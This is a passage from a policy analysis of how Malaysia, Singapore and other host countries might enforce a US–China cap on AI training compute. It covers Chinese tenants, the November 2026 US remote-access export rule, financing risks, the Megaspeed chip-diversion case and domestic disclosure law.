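The Natixis percentages combine owners with tenants, and The Business Times notes that it is unclear what makes an owner China-linked. They also include ordinary servers such as TikTok's, so the Chinese share of AI chips could be much higher or lower than 32 percent. The estimates are good evidence that Malaysia depends on Chinese tenants far more than Singapore does, but they give little indication of how much AI training either country would lose under a cap.

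### What losing them would cost

CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated in November how much the new American rules could hurt Malaysia's economy. In its worst case, data center operations are disrupted for six months and developers postpone 25 percent of the capacity under construction, which would lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. In an economy of roughly RM2 trillion, that is a little under RM4 billion, or about $1 billion. Morgan Stanley estimates a similar loss of about 0.2 points for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in 2027 and 2028, according to Mint's *Morgan Stanley Sees Asean Stock Opportunity Despite US Chip Curb* (2026).

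These numbers are small for an industry that makes up more than a third of Malaysia's approved investment. Much of the difference arises because a country that doesn't buy the chips doesn't have to import them. A cap could do more damage than CIMB's worst case, which assumes that operations recover after six months, because it could last for many years. Morgan Stanley also expects American customers to fill some of the gap, which they might be unable to do if the cap limited them too.

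The losses would be much more concentrated than one would guess from the national figure. Neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips with borrowed money and rent them out, would be among the first to fail. A neocloud that needs to rent out 80 percent of its chips to break even would lose money if a tenant using a quarter of them left, until it found another. Many would lose all their rental income at once. Hashrate Index, an industry site, says that most debt-funded clusters have a customer under contract before the chips arrive, so they are in effect either full or empty. It gives a break-even point of about 70 percent for owners who fund themselves and rent chips on the open market.

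The collateral for the loans makes this worse. *Data centre financing may hit the brakes*, in The Business Times, reports that banks often lend against customer contracts and sometimes against the chips. If new rules forced out a Chinese tenant, the income from that contract would stop. The chips would also be worth less if other owners were selling or renting out theirs at the same time. Lenders have begun to write this risk into their terms. A proposed $300 million loan to GMI Cloud, for chips in Thailand that Tencent would use, would fall due in full if the US government put Tencent on a list of restricted parties.

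The November rule showed how quickly financing can stop. Within about two weeks, lenders had delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, and one bank had dropped out of a $372 million loan for a Malaysian site that serves Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*. A lawyer at Reed Smith says in The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) that an operator that loses its tenant may still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest.

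The large banks are fairly safe. The Business Times' *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing* reports that data centers make up 3 to 5 percent of lending at Singapore's three biggest banks and 0.6 percent at Maybank, Malaysia's largest. OCBC, one of the Singapore banks, says AI training accounts for less than half a percent of its data center financing. Natixis counts $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans that groups of banks make together) for Southeast Asian data centers since 2023, and ties only $3.6 billion of that to Chinese owners and tenants. That figure probably understates the Chinese connection, because Chinese technology companies also borrow centrally. For example, fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion toward a single ByteDance loan that would finance data centers in the region.

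### Who would lobby for and against enforcement

In Malaysia, the strongest opposition would probably come from operators with large Chinese tenants, such as Bridge and DayOne, and from the neoclouds. Johor landowners who hoped to sell them sites would have reason to join. American investors in some of these companies might join too, and they could lobby in Washington as well as in Kuala Lumpur. Each of these groups could lose a large part of its business, and a loss like that usually motivates people to organize more than a fraction of a percentage point of national growth does.

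Banks with loans to such operators would want Chinese tenants to stay, but no bank wants to finance a company that Washington has blacklisted. The Standard's *Banks press Southeast Asia data center clients on US chip curbs* reports that Citigroup, DBS and others are already asking clients who uses their chips and demanding proof that they follow American rules. These banks are doing some of the US government's enforcement, and they would probably do the same under a cap if breaking it brought American penalties.

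Residents have their own complaints. A hyperscale data center uses about five million liters of water a day for cooling, according to Zaikariah. Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026) reports that activists in Johor and other states have held protests. Residents would probably welcome limits on new construction, but they have little reason to care whether an existing site trains models or runs them.

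Malaysia's builders and its national power company look like allies of enforcement today. Malaysian firms won a record RM18.2 billion of data center construction contracts in 2026, and the builders that Kenanga Investment Bank follows work mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects the power company, Tenaga Nasional, to gain from American demand. These companies can accept the November rule because their American customers remain free to expand. A cap on training runs might not change that, since American hyperscalers could keep building for inference. A cap on total compute would limit American customers too, giving the builders and the power company the same reason to resist it as the operators with Chinese tenants.

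In the Gulf, much of this argument would take place inside the state, because the government that would enforce the cap also owns part of the business. In India, Reliance and Airtel would have little reason to oppose a limit on training as long as they could keep selling access to finished models.

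## How Washington and Beijing can reward or punish a host

A host that ignored the cap, or enforced it against only one side, would have to consider how the United States and China could respond. The United States could act fastest by restricting the supply of chips, since its export rules still apply to Nvidia's products in other countries. China has fewer quick options, but it is a major trading partner of every host.

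### The remote-access rule, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, as BIS (2026) had reminded them in guidance that May. It was less clear whether they needed one for chips that a Malaysian company would own and rent to a Chinese one.

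Suppose an operator in Johor orders 1,000 new Nvidia chips and plans to rent most of them to a Chinese AI developer. The exporter needs a license if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. About 330 of Nvidia's newer chips reach that level, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, so five 72-chip racks would exceed it.

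The operator could not avoid the rule by putting 300 chips in each of several buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites that work as a single pool count together, even if only a network connects them. Renting the chips to a Singaporean company that trained models for the Chinese developer would not help either, because the rule also covers intermediaries.

The exporter must also find out how the operator checks its customers, including whether it checks who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS will presume the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping, as Katten explains. An operator could therefore lose its chip supply for keeping its customers' names secret, even if none of them was Chinese.

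The rule also covers chips already in Johor. If the operator bought them for a local bank and later rented them to a Chinese developer, BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even though the chips had not moved. This applies to anyone who holds the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, according to WilmerHale. Operators that already supplied Chinese companies on this scale have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. BIS will decide case by case. It has given no criteria and expects about a hundred more applications a year, according to ChinaTalk.

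The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products an app shows, as long as the exporter reports it. This could matter a great deal in Johor, where DayOne, which runs the two largest sites, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, warned that a broad reading would make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". But Katten notes that another passage of the rule requires operators serving recommender systems to have a license after 90 days, so the exemption is uncertain.

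The separate licenses for shipping chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil apply regardless of how the chips will be used. Oracle, as an American company, can bring chips into Johor without a shipping license if the exporter files monthly reports. It would still need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer, because the data center controls have no exception for American operators.

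The shipping licenses give Washington direct leverage over host governments. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider how well a country's export controls work and how far the country cooperates with American enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS could therefore refuse chips to a Malaysian company because of something the Malaysian government had failed to do.

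Washington can use the same system to reward hosts. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS will presume approval for the United Arab Emirates, which received a separate favorable rule in July 2026. Saudi Arabia belongs to a group of countries with the same presumption. India is not among the five countries that need the new shipping licenses, but it could lose that advantage because the Commerce Secretary can add others.

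### Doubts about the law and its enforcement

The rule reverses BIS's earlier advice that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity. BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend its authority to remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The law firm WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without that law.

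BIS could argue that it is still regulating chips and only setting conditions on their use abroad. That argument looks stronger for new shipments, which BIS can clearly license, than for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully before the rule existed. Few operators would want to test the argument in court, because they need BIS to approve their next delivery.

BIS also claims that an older rule already covered part of this business. It says exporters have always needed a license to supply a data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the compute. It urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If BIS is right, some of Johor's suppliers may have broken the law before November, and Washington could pursue them even if a court struck down the new rule.

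The rule's enforcement is more doubtful than its legal basis. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to apply it. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but Commerce had not. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

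ChinaTalk estimates that China's supply of compute for frontier training would fall a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028 for every additional 10 percentage points of its rented compute that the rule stops. Stopping 80 percent instead of 30 percent would therefore add more than five months to the delay. The estimate is for computing power, so Chinese models might fall behind by less.

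Hosts also have reason to doubt that any American chip policy will last. The United States rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set ceilings for middle-tier countries and limited where even the most trusted operators could put their computing power, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department objected that it would downgrade dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status, and some lawmakers feared that its limits would send buyers to China, as CNA's *US warns against use of Huawei Ascend AI chips 'anywhere'* reports. Nvidia and AMD had lobbied against the rule.

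By July 2025, the Commerce Department had drafted new restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. The government issued shipping controls for the two countries sixteen months later. In between, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell H200-class chips to China. Trump has since suggested that sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. Direct sales would take Chinese customers away from host states even if Washington did not want to punish those states.

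Announcing a rule can still do damage before anyone enforces it. On November 17, two days before the remote-access rule took effect, shares in the Malaysian companies MN Holdings and Critical Holdings fell by nearly 20 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. Singapore began talks with American officials about how they would apply the rule.

### Blacklists, tariffs and weapons

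Washington can also put a company on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. Anyone sending the company goods covered by American export rules then needs a license, which BIS normally refuses. In September 2025 BIS added 32 entities, including one in India, one in Singapore and two in the United Arab Emirates, according to Mondaq's *BIS Announces Addition Of 32 Entities To The Entity List* (2025). BIS's reasons included diverting goods to Russia, Iran and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, but not renting out compute.

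Washington could blacklist data center operators next. In May 2025 BIS warned that it might blacklist foreign companies that train models for Chinese-headquartered firms if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Blacklisting lets a government punish one operator without cutting off a whole country. Banks would probably stop lending to a blacklisted operator at once, though its existing chips would keep working.

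Under the remote-access rule, Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). As reported, the rule leaves Commerce to decide what counts as tolerating evasion, and Commerce could mistake a host with too few inspectors for one that had chosen not to inspect.

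Import restrictions and tariffs would hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI. The United States has already used tariffs to punish a country for dealing with a rival. In August 2025, it added 25 percentage points to its tariffs on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. Tariffs can start quickly, but the lost sales build up over months, and American buyers bear some of the cost.

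Arms sales and security guarantees would take even longer to affect a host's behavior. Weapons deliveries take years, and if the United States withdrew military protection, it could lose bases and influence that matter more to it than one data center. Washington would therefore be more likely to reward a host for enforcing the cap by offering closer defense ties than to punish one by ending existing ties.

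### China's means of pressure

The state-run Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chip* reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the remote-access rule "economic coercion" and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade and technological cooperation with other countries. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute. Both ministries directed their complaints at Washington. Malaysia and Singapore had not chosen the restrictions, so Beijing had little reason to punish them. It might be more willing to punish a host that chose to expel Chinese companies.

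Trade is China's broadest means of pressure. In 2020 China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal. That November its embassy in Canberra gave journalists a list of 14 grievances, including the exclusion of Huawei from Australia's 5G network. Technology was only part of the dispute, so the case doesn't show that China would do the same over data centers alone. Australia found other buyers for much of its coal and barley fairly quickly, but its winemakers had more trouble.

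China can act faster when it controls a material or component that others need, and it has used such control most successfully against the United States. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) records that in November 2025 Washington suspended for one year a rule extending its blacklists to affiliates of listed companies. In the same truce, China agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* reports that a year later, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated.

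Smaller countries have faced similar pressure. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker, which is based in the Netherlands. European carmakers warned within weeks that they might have to stop production, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention in November. Malaysia, which has a large electronics industry, would be more exposed to this kind of pressure than the United Arab Emirates.

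China can also penalize companies that comply with foreign restrictions. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organizations to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue in Chinese courts. In May 2025 the Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who enforced American guidance against Huawei's AI chips could be breaking Chinese law. A bank with branches in both countries could face penalties in China for obeying American restrictions, while a data center operator with no business in China would face much less risk.

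Beijing could tell Chinese tenants to leave, but this would be a weak threat for now, because Chinese developers would lose much of the compute they use to train their most advanced models. Washington's remote-access rule weakens the threat further, because Beijing cannot withdraw tenants that the rule has already driven away.

### What a host could replace within a year

The table gives rough judgments for a host that lost one of these things suddenly.

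| Loss | When it would start to hurt | Replacement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| New American-designed AI chips | Weeks, at sites waiting for deliveries | Unlikely on a large scale |
| Large Chinese tenants | Weeks to months | Partial, if American companies want the space |
| Export sales to either power | Months | Possible for goods with many buyers |
| Chinese minerals or components | Weeks, where factories hold little stock | Unlikely for specialized parts |
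| Weapons and military protection | Years | Very unlikely |

Of the possible penalties, losing access to new chips would come closest to ending a host's data center business. But existing chips would keep working, so a ban would hurt Saudi Arabia, which plans to expand, more than Singapore. China's trade measures might cost a host more in total, but they would mainly affect other industries and would take longer to influence decisions about data centers.

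### Whether Huawei could fill the gap

People who think American control of chips will decide how hosts respond assume that hosts have no other supplier. Critics say that denying hosts chips will push them toward Huawei, whose Ascend processors are China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's. American officials take this possibility seriously. The Bangkok Post reports that they want other countries to build AI on American technology before China can offer a compelling alternative.

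Huawei probably could not replace Nvidia in large host states within a year, given the size of China's own supply. IFP estimates China's compute at the end of 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 million without remote and smuggled chips. The lower figure still includes Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally, so it is an upper limit on the Chinese-made chips that Huawei and its competitors have supplied to Chinese users over several years. Huawei's output in a single year must be well below it.

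Chinese customers would also want most of that output. If they lost the million or so H100-equivalents they use abroad, they would have to look for replacements at home. The November rule also tightened checks on chips that factories outside China make for Chinese designers. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have paused shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. The two Chinese companies may now need more chips from Huawei, which would leave fewer for Malaysia or Saudi Arabia.

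ByteDance and Alibaba chose Nvidia chips for the data centers they planned to run themselves in Southeast Asia. Both could have asked Huawei for chips instead, so their choice suggests that Nvidia's were better, easier to get in quantity, or both.

Buying from Huawei carries legal risks too. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. Within a week it changed the announcement to a warning about the risks of using them, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). The guidance itself still told companies to check that the supplier had all the required American licenses. A host that bought Ascend chips to escape American pressure could therefore face more of it.

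The critics have a stronger case if a host wants a smaller system for its own government and universities. A cluster equal to 10,000 H100s would be only 0.4 percent of the 2.5 million, so Huawei could probably spare it for a country that Beijing wanted to win over. That cluster could reach the Scher draft's training limit in about three days. Huawei can't yet support Malaysia's hosting business, but it could supply enough chips to break a strict cap. As Chinese production grows over several years, American control of chips will probably give Washington less power over hosts.

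### Pressure under a joint cap

If the two powers agreed on a cap, a host that lost access to American chips for breaking it could not buy Chinese ones instead, at least on paper. If Washington stopped Nvidia's sales to that host, China would have to stop Huawei's as well. Beijing would also have no reason to punish a host for removing a Chinese tenant that had exceeded limits China had accepted. A host that imports its chips would find it very hard to refuse both powers together.

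These rewards and punishments would support the cap only if both powers wanted the host to comply. Either power could instead quietly excuse or reward a host that gave it hidden capacity. Washington could approve a license or leave an operator off the Entity List, and Beijing could let Huawei deliver undeclared chips. Each decision would look like ordinary administration, especially under rules that let officials decide case by case. The two governments have also shown that they will ease export controls in return for trade concessions, so a deal on minerals might determine whether a host is punished.

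Until China can export many more AI chips, a host would have more to fear from helping China cheat on the cap than from helping the United States cheat. Washington could stop chip deliveries to the host within weeks, and the host could not find enough replacements. Beijing could hurt the host's trade, but it could not take away the Nvidia chips that American companies were using to train AI models. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to demand strict inspections of American data centers in host countries before signing an agreement.

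## Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia and Singapore have both come under American pressure over the Chinese companies that use their data centers, but they have responded differently. The two countries are nearly a single market, and operators, tenants and chips constantly move between them. The data center operator DayOne has its headquarters in Singapore and its largest sites in Johor, and until January 2025 it was part of GDS, a big Chinese operator. In one case that Singapore's police are investigating, companies bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia without selling them in Singapore.

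Natixis estimates that the Chinese share of live data center capacity is much smaller in Singapore than in Malaysia. Singapore's shortage of power and water probably explains part of the difference. Singapore stopped building new data centers for three years, until January 2022, and in 2024 announced that it would allow only another 300 megawatts in the near term, according to The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*. Developers went to Johor, in Malaysia, where land and electricity were cheaper.

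### What Malaysia could lose

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data center and cloud investment across 86 projects between January and September 2026, which made up 35.2 percent of all approvals. In 2021 the figure was RM1.25 billion, or 0.4 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The Straits Times reports that the United States was the largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each. These add up to about RM136 billion, more than the data center total, so they must include other industries.

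People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said in November that the country's 117 data centers, including planned ones, would need about 23.5 gigawatts at full power, nearly 17 times that capacity. At least 55 were operating, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*, a report on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET.

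Many of Malaysia's planned data centers may never open. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators may have reserved electricity far ahead of demand, half of it for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen". But if Malaysia built even a quarter of what it has planned, it would have about four times its present capacity. The AI data centers among the new sites would need chips that only American companies can now supply in quantity. Malaysia could therefore lose more from a long halt in chip deliveries than from the departure of its present Chinese tenants.

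### From Huawei chips to an export permit

In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced that the country would be the first outside China to run servers with Huawei's Ascend chips "at national scale", with 3,000 units deployed by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day without explanation, according to Yong, in *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US*. The US Commerce Department had warned companies about Ascend chips only days before, and the White House had noticed the project. The timing suggests that Malaysia backed down to avoid a dispute with Washington, but neither government has confirmed this, and it is unclear whether the project went ahead.

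The project was small by the standards of Johor, but a strict cap would have covered it. Two companies at the launch planned to install 3,000 processors, so the minister's "units" were probably chips. If each had matched an H100, which is generous to Huawei, and run at 40 percent of its peak:

3,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.2 × 10^18) ≈ 830,000 seconds, or about 10 days

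The system could have reached the training limit in the Scher draft in a week and a half.

A month later Malaysia had to respond to a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown there in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to train AI models on Nvidia chips and take the models home. The trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law. But it said that Malaysian law did not treat Nvidia servers as controlled goods and that data centers "are free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). China's Foreign Ministry said it opposed "coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China".

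In July 2025, after more American pressure, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American-made high-performance chips or move them through the country. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates this requirement to July 2026. That must be a mistake, because The Star described the permit in September 2025, and The Jakarta Post's version of the same article, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), gives the year as 2025.

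The permit made smuggling harder but did not affect renting. A Chinese operator could still import Nvidia chips and use them inside Malaysia. Customs officers do seem to be checking exports, though nobody knows how many illicit shipments they have missed. They intercepted at least five illicit shipments of advanced chips in 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *What to know about Megaspeed, blacklisted tech firm with opaque ties*.

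### A trade agreement that is not in force

Malaysia also signed a trade agreement with the United States, on October 26, 2025. The agreement's economic-security clauses would commit Malaysia to align with American export controls and to stop companies on its territory from undermining them. If those clauses applied, they would have required Malaysia to support the November 2026 rule.

The trade agreement's provisions do not apply. Malay Mail's *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices* (2026) explains that the agreement takes effect only after both governments notify each other in writing that they have ratified it. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the deal was based on. Washington then set a 10 percent tariff for all countries, lower than the roughly 19 percent Malaysia had accepted. In March Johari called the agreement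 "null and void", and The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling* treated this as a withdrawal.

Malaysia's government has since described the agreement as unratified rather than dead. In July Johari said he would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Whether the agreement was dead or only unratified, its security clauses did not bind Malaysia.

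Malaysia has had little reason to hurry to ratify its trade agreement with the United States. Trade between the two countries grew by 10.1 percent in the first four months of 2026 without it, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In 2025 Malaysia had a trade surplus of RM98 billion with the United States and a deficit of RM146 billion with China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ART not ratified as US focusing on similar deals with Asean countries* (2026). The United States could therefore hurt Malaysian exporters, and China could hurt factories that depend on Chinese parts.

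### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began as part of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in 2023. Bloomberg, as cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, calls it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is accused of moving chips to China, and also of keeping chips in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese customers. Moving the chips to China without a license would have broken American law, but the law on renting them was much less clear before November 2026.

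US authorities began investigating in late 2024. Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations in server purchases by several companies, including Megaspeed. They learned of Washington's interest only on June 24, 2025, when American officials came to check on Megaspeed's chips, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). That day, the police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, and took her passport.

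The police needed to find out whether the servers had left Malaysia for another country. They asked Supermicro, an American server maker, for information, but the company's cooperation was limited. Singapore asked the US government for help with Supermicro in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but had received little help by November 2026.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The Ministry of Home Affairs published this account four days after the case became a scandal, when Singapore had good reason to explain why it had let her go. Still, the account gives dates for the requests, and American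 officials could dispute those dates if they were wrong.

Malaysia and Singapore would probably cooperate with a United States–China cap on computing power if it left room for their existing data centers. Both countries trade heavily with the United States and China, and both have already acted on the movement of advanced chips. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips and were shipped to Malaysia. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips. Malaysia may have more to lose from a cap because Johor's data center industry is growing quickly, while Singapore already limits new data centers because land and power are scarce.

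Malaysia at first did not investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. On November 10 Johari said this was because the government had no "credible evidence" and no formal request from another country. Two days later he said that if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own use in data centers, he could not see what law the government could use to investigate it. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that on November 13 his ministry said it had never cleared either company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country.

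These statements are more consistent than they may seem, because Malaysian law controlled chips leaving the country but not who used them inside it. If Speedmatrix's chips had stayed in Johor, the company would not have needed an export permit, even if every user was in China.

The United States then put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List on November 23 (November 24 in Asia). It cited a risk that they would divert chips to unauthorized users, which requires less evidence than proving diversion in court. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix.

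Malaysia reacted the same day. Its investment authority would advise data center operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. This went further than the listing, which does not require landlords to evict the companies on it. But the notice was only advice, and Johari said on November 30 that the American restrictions on the seven might be temporary.

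Some data center owners had moved faster than the government. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, after US authorities opened their investigation. DayOne told its lenders in late November that it would end the 18-megawatt lease of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, within 90 days, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*. DayOne hopes to sell shares in the United States, and sources told Bloomberg that it must cut every link to Megaspeed to win back investors, so it might well have dropped Speedmatrix without Malaysia's advice.

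The clearest evidence of smuggling appeared on November 30, when Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed that a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips found in Shanghai was one it had delivered legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Financing documents linked the rack to a data center associated with Alice Huang, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The serial numbers prove that the rack reached China but not who sent it, and Gigabyte did not name the customer. The Rakyat Post also reports that Malaysia admitted having no specific law against re-exporting chips. This is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 permit requirement, which would have applied to anyone shipping the rack out of Malaysia in late 2025.

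Those 72 chips equal about 165 H100s by the measure in the American rule, a tiny number compared with the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. The larger allegations concern renting. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate (Tan Ai Leng, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). YTL denied helping to transfer American chips to China and said its leases followed local and American rules. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. The American and Singaporean investigations of Megaspeed were both still open in late November.

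### Why Malaysia did not know who was using the chips

Johari told Parliament on December 1 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked Washington for a list of the buyers, and he also wanted Nvidia to name its Malaysian customers and share what it knew about them.

Malaysia lacked this information because its laws had never required anyone to provide it. Importers of AI chips did not need a license, and data center operators did not have to disclose their end users. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told a Malaysian newspaper that most operators had also promised their clients confidentiality. A colocation operator, which only houses the servers, may not know who uses them.

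Nvidia had stricter rules than the government. It required its cloud partners in Malaysia to provide some information about their customers and to limit their Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. Those partners are only part of the market, and it is unclear how carefully Nvidia checked what they told it.

Malaysian officials could have asked data center investors who would use their chips, but they did not. They were willing to turn investors away for other reasons. Johor set up a committee in 2024 to vet data center projects, and by late that year it had rejected about 30 percent of applications for failing to show that they would use water and energy sustainably.

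In *Offshore Embeddedness Beyond the Wall*, Yang and Li (2025) studied how Alibaba and Tencent built cloud businesses in five Southeast Asian countries between 2015 and 2024. They argue that governments there act as gatekeepers, using audits and rules on local data storage to obtain investment and training in return for market access. They also say the region's regulators have the legal authority and technical skill to enforce such rules. But their examples concern personal data and online platforms, and Malaysia's experience suggests that a government can regulate data well while knowing little about chips.

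The planned Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill would fill some of the gaps. The government expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027. The table compares present rules with what ministers have said about the new disclosure requirements. GPUs are the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI.

| Activity | Rule in late 2026 | Planned disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Building a data center | Approval needed | Operator, location and electricity use |
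| Importing American-controlled GPUs | No license | Number imported |
| Renting them to a foreign company | No duty to name end users | Customer information, in a form not yet settled |
| Exporting them | Permit since July 2025 | No change announced |
| Importing or renting out other GPUs | No license and no duty to name end users | None |

The last row would be a problem for a cap because Johari has said that operators will have to declare only GPUs that fall under American export controls. The 3,000 Huawei chips announced in 2025 might therefore never appear in the register. Malaysia would also stop counting a model of Nvidia chip if Washington lifted its export controls on that model. This suits a law meant to satisfy Washington, but a joint cap would have to count every advanced chip, whoever made it. Malaysia could still widen the bill fairly easily, since Parliament has not yet seen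 it.

In the meantime, the government has told operators that use the most advanced chips to follow the American rules directly, The Rakyat Post reports.

### How Singapore uses its own law

Under a policy its Ministry of Home Affairs set out on November 12, Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". It does expect companies to take such controls into account, and it does not accept companies using Singapore to get around them by fraud or dishonesty.

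Singapore enforces the policy through its law on fraud. Because of American rules, server makers ask buyers where the equipment will go and who will use it. A buyer in Singapore who lies in reply may be committing fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offenses that included fraud of this kind over server purchases. The government says that no other country asked for the investigation. The ministry's statement does not report any convictions.

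Singapore can therefore use its fraud law to punish someone for breaking American controls without making those controls part of its own law, but only if that person lied. Prosecutors could not use the fraud law against an operator in Singapore that honestly declared it would rent its chips to ByteDance.

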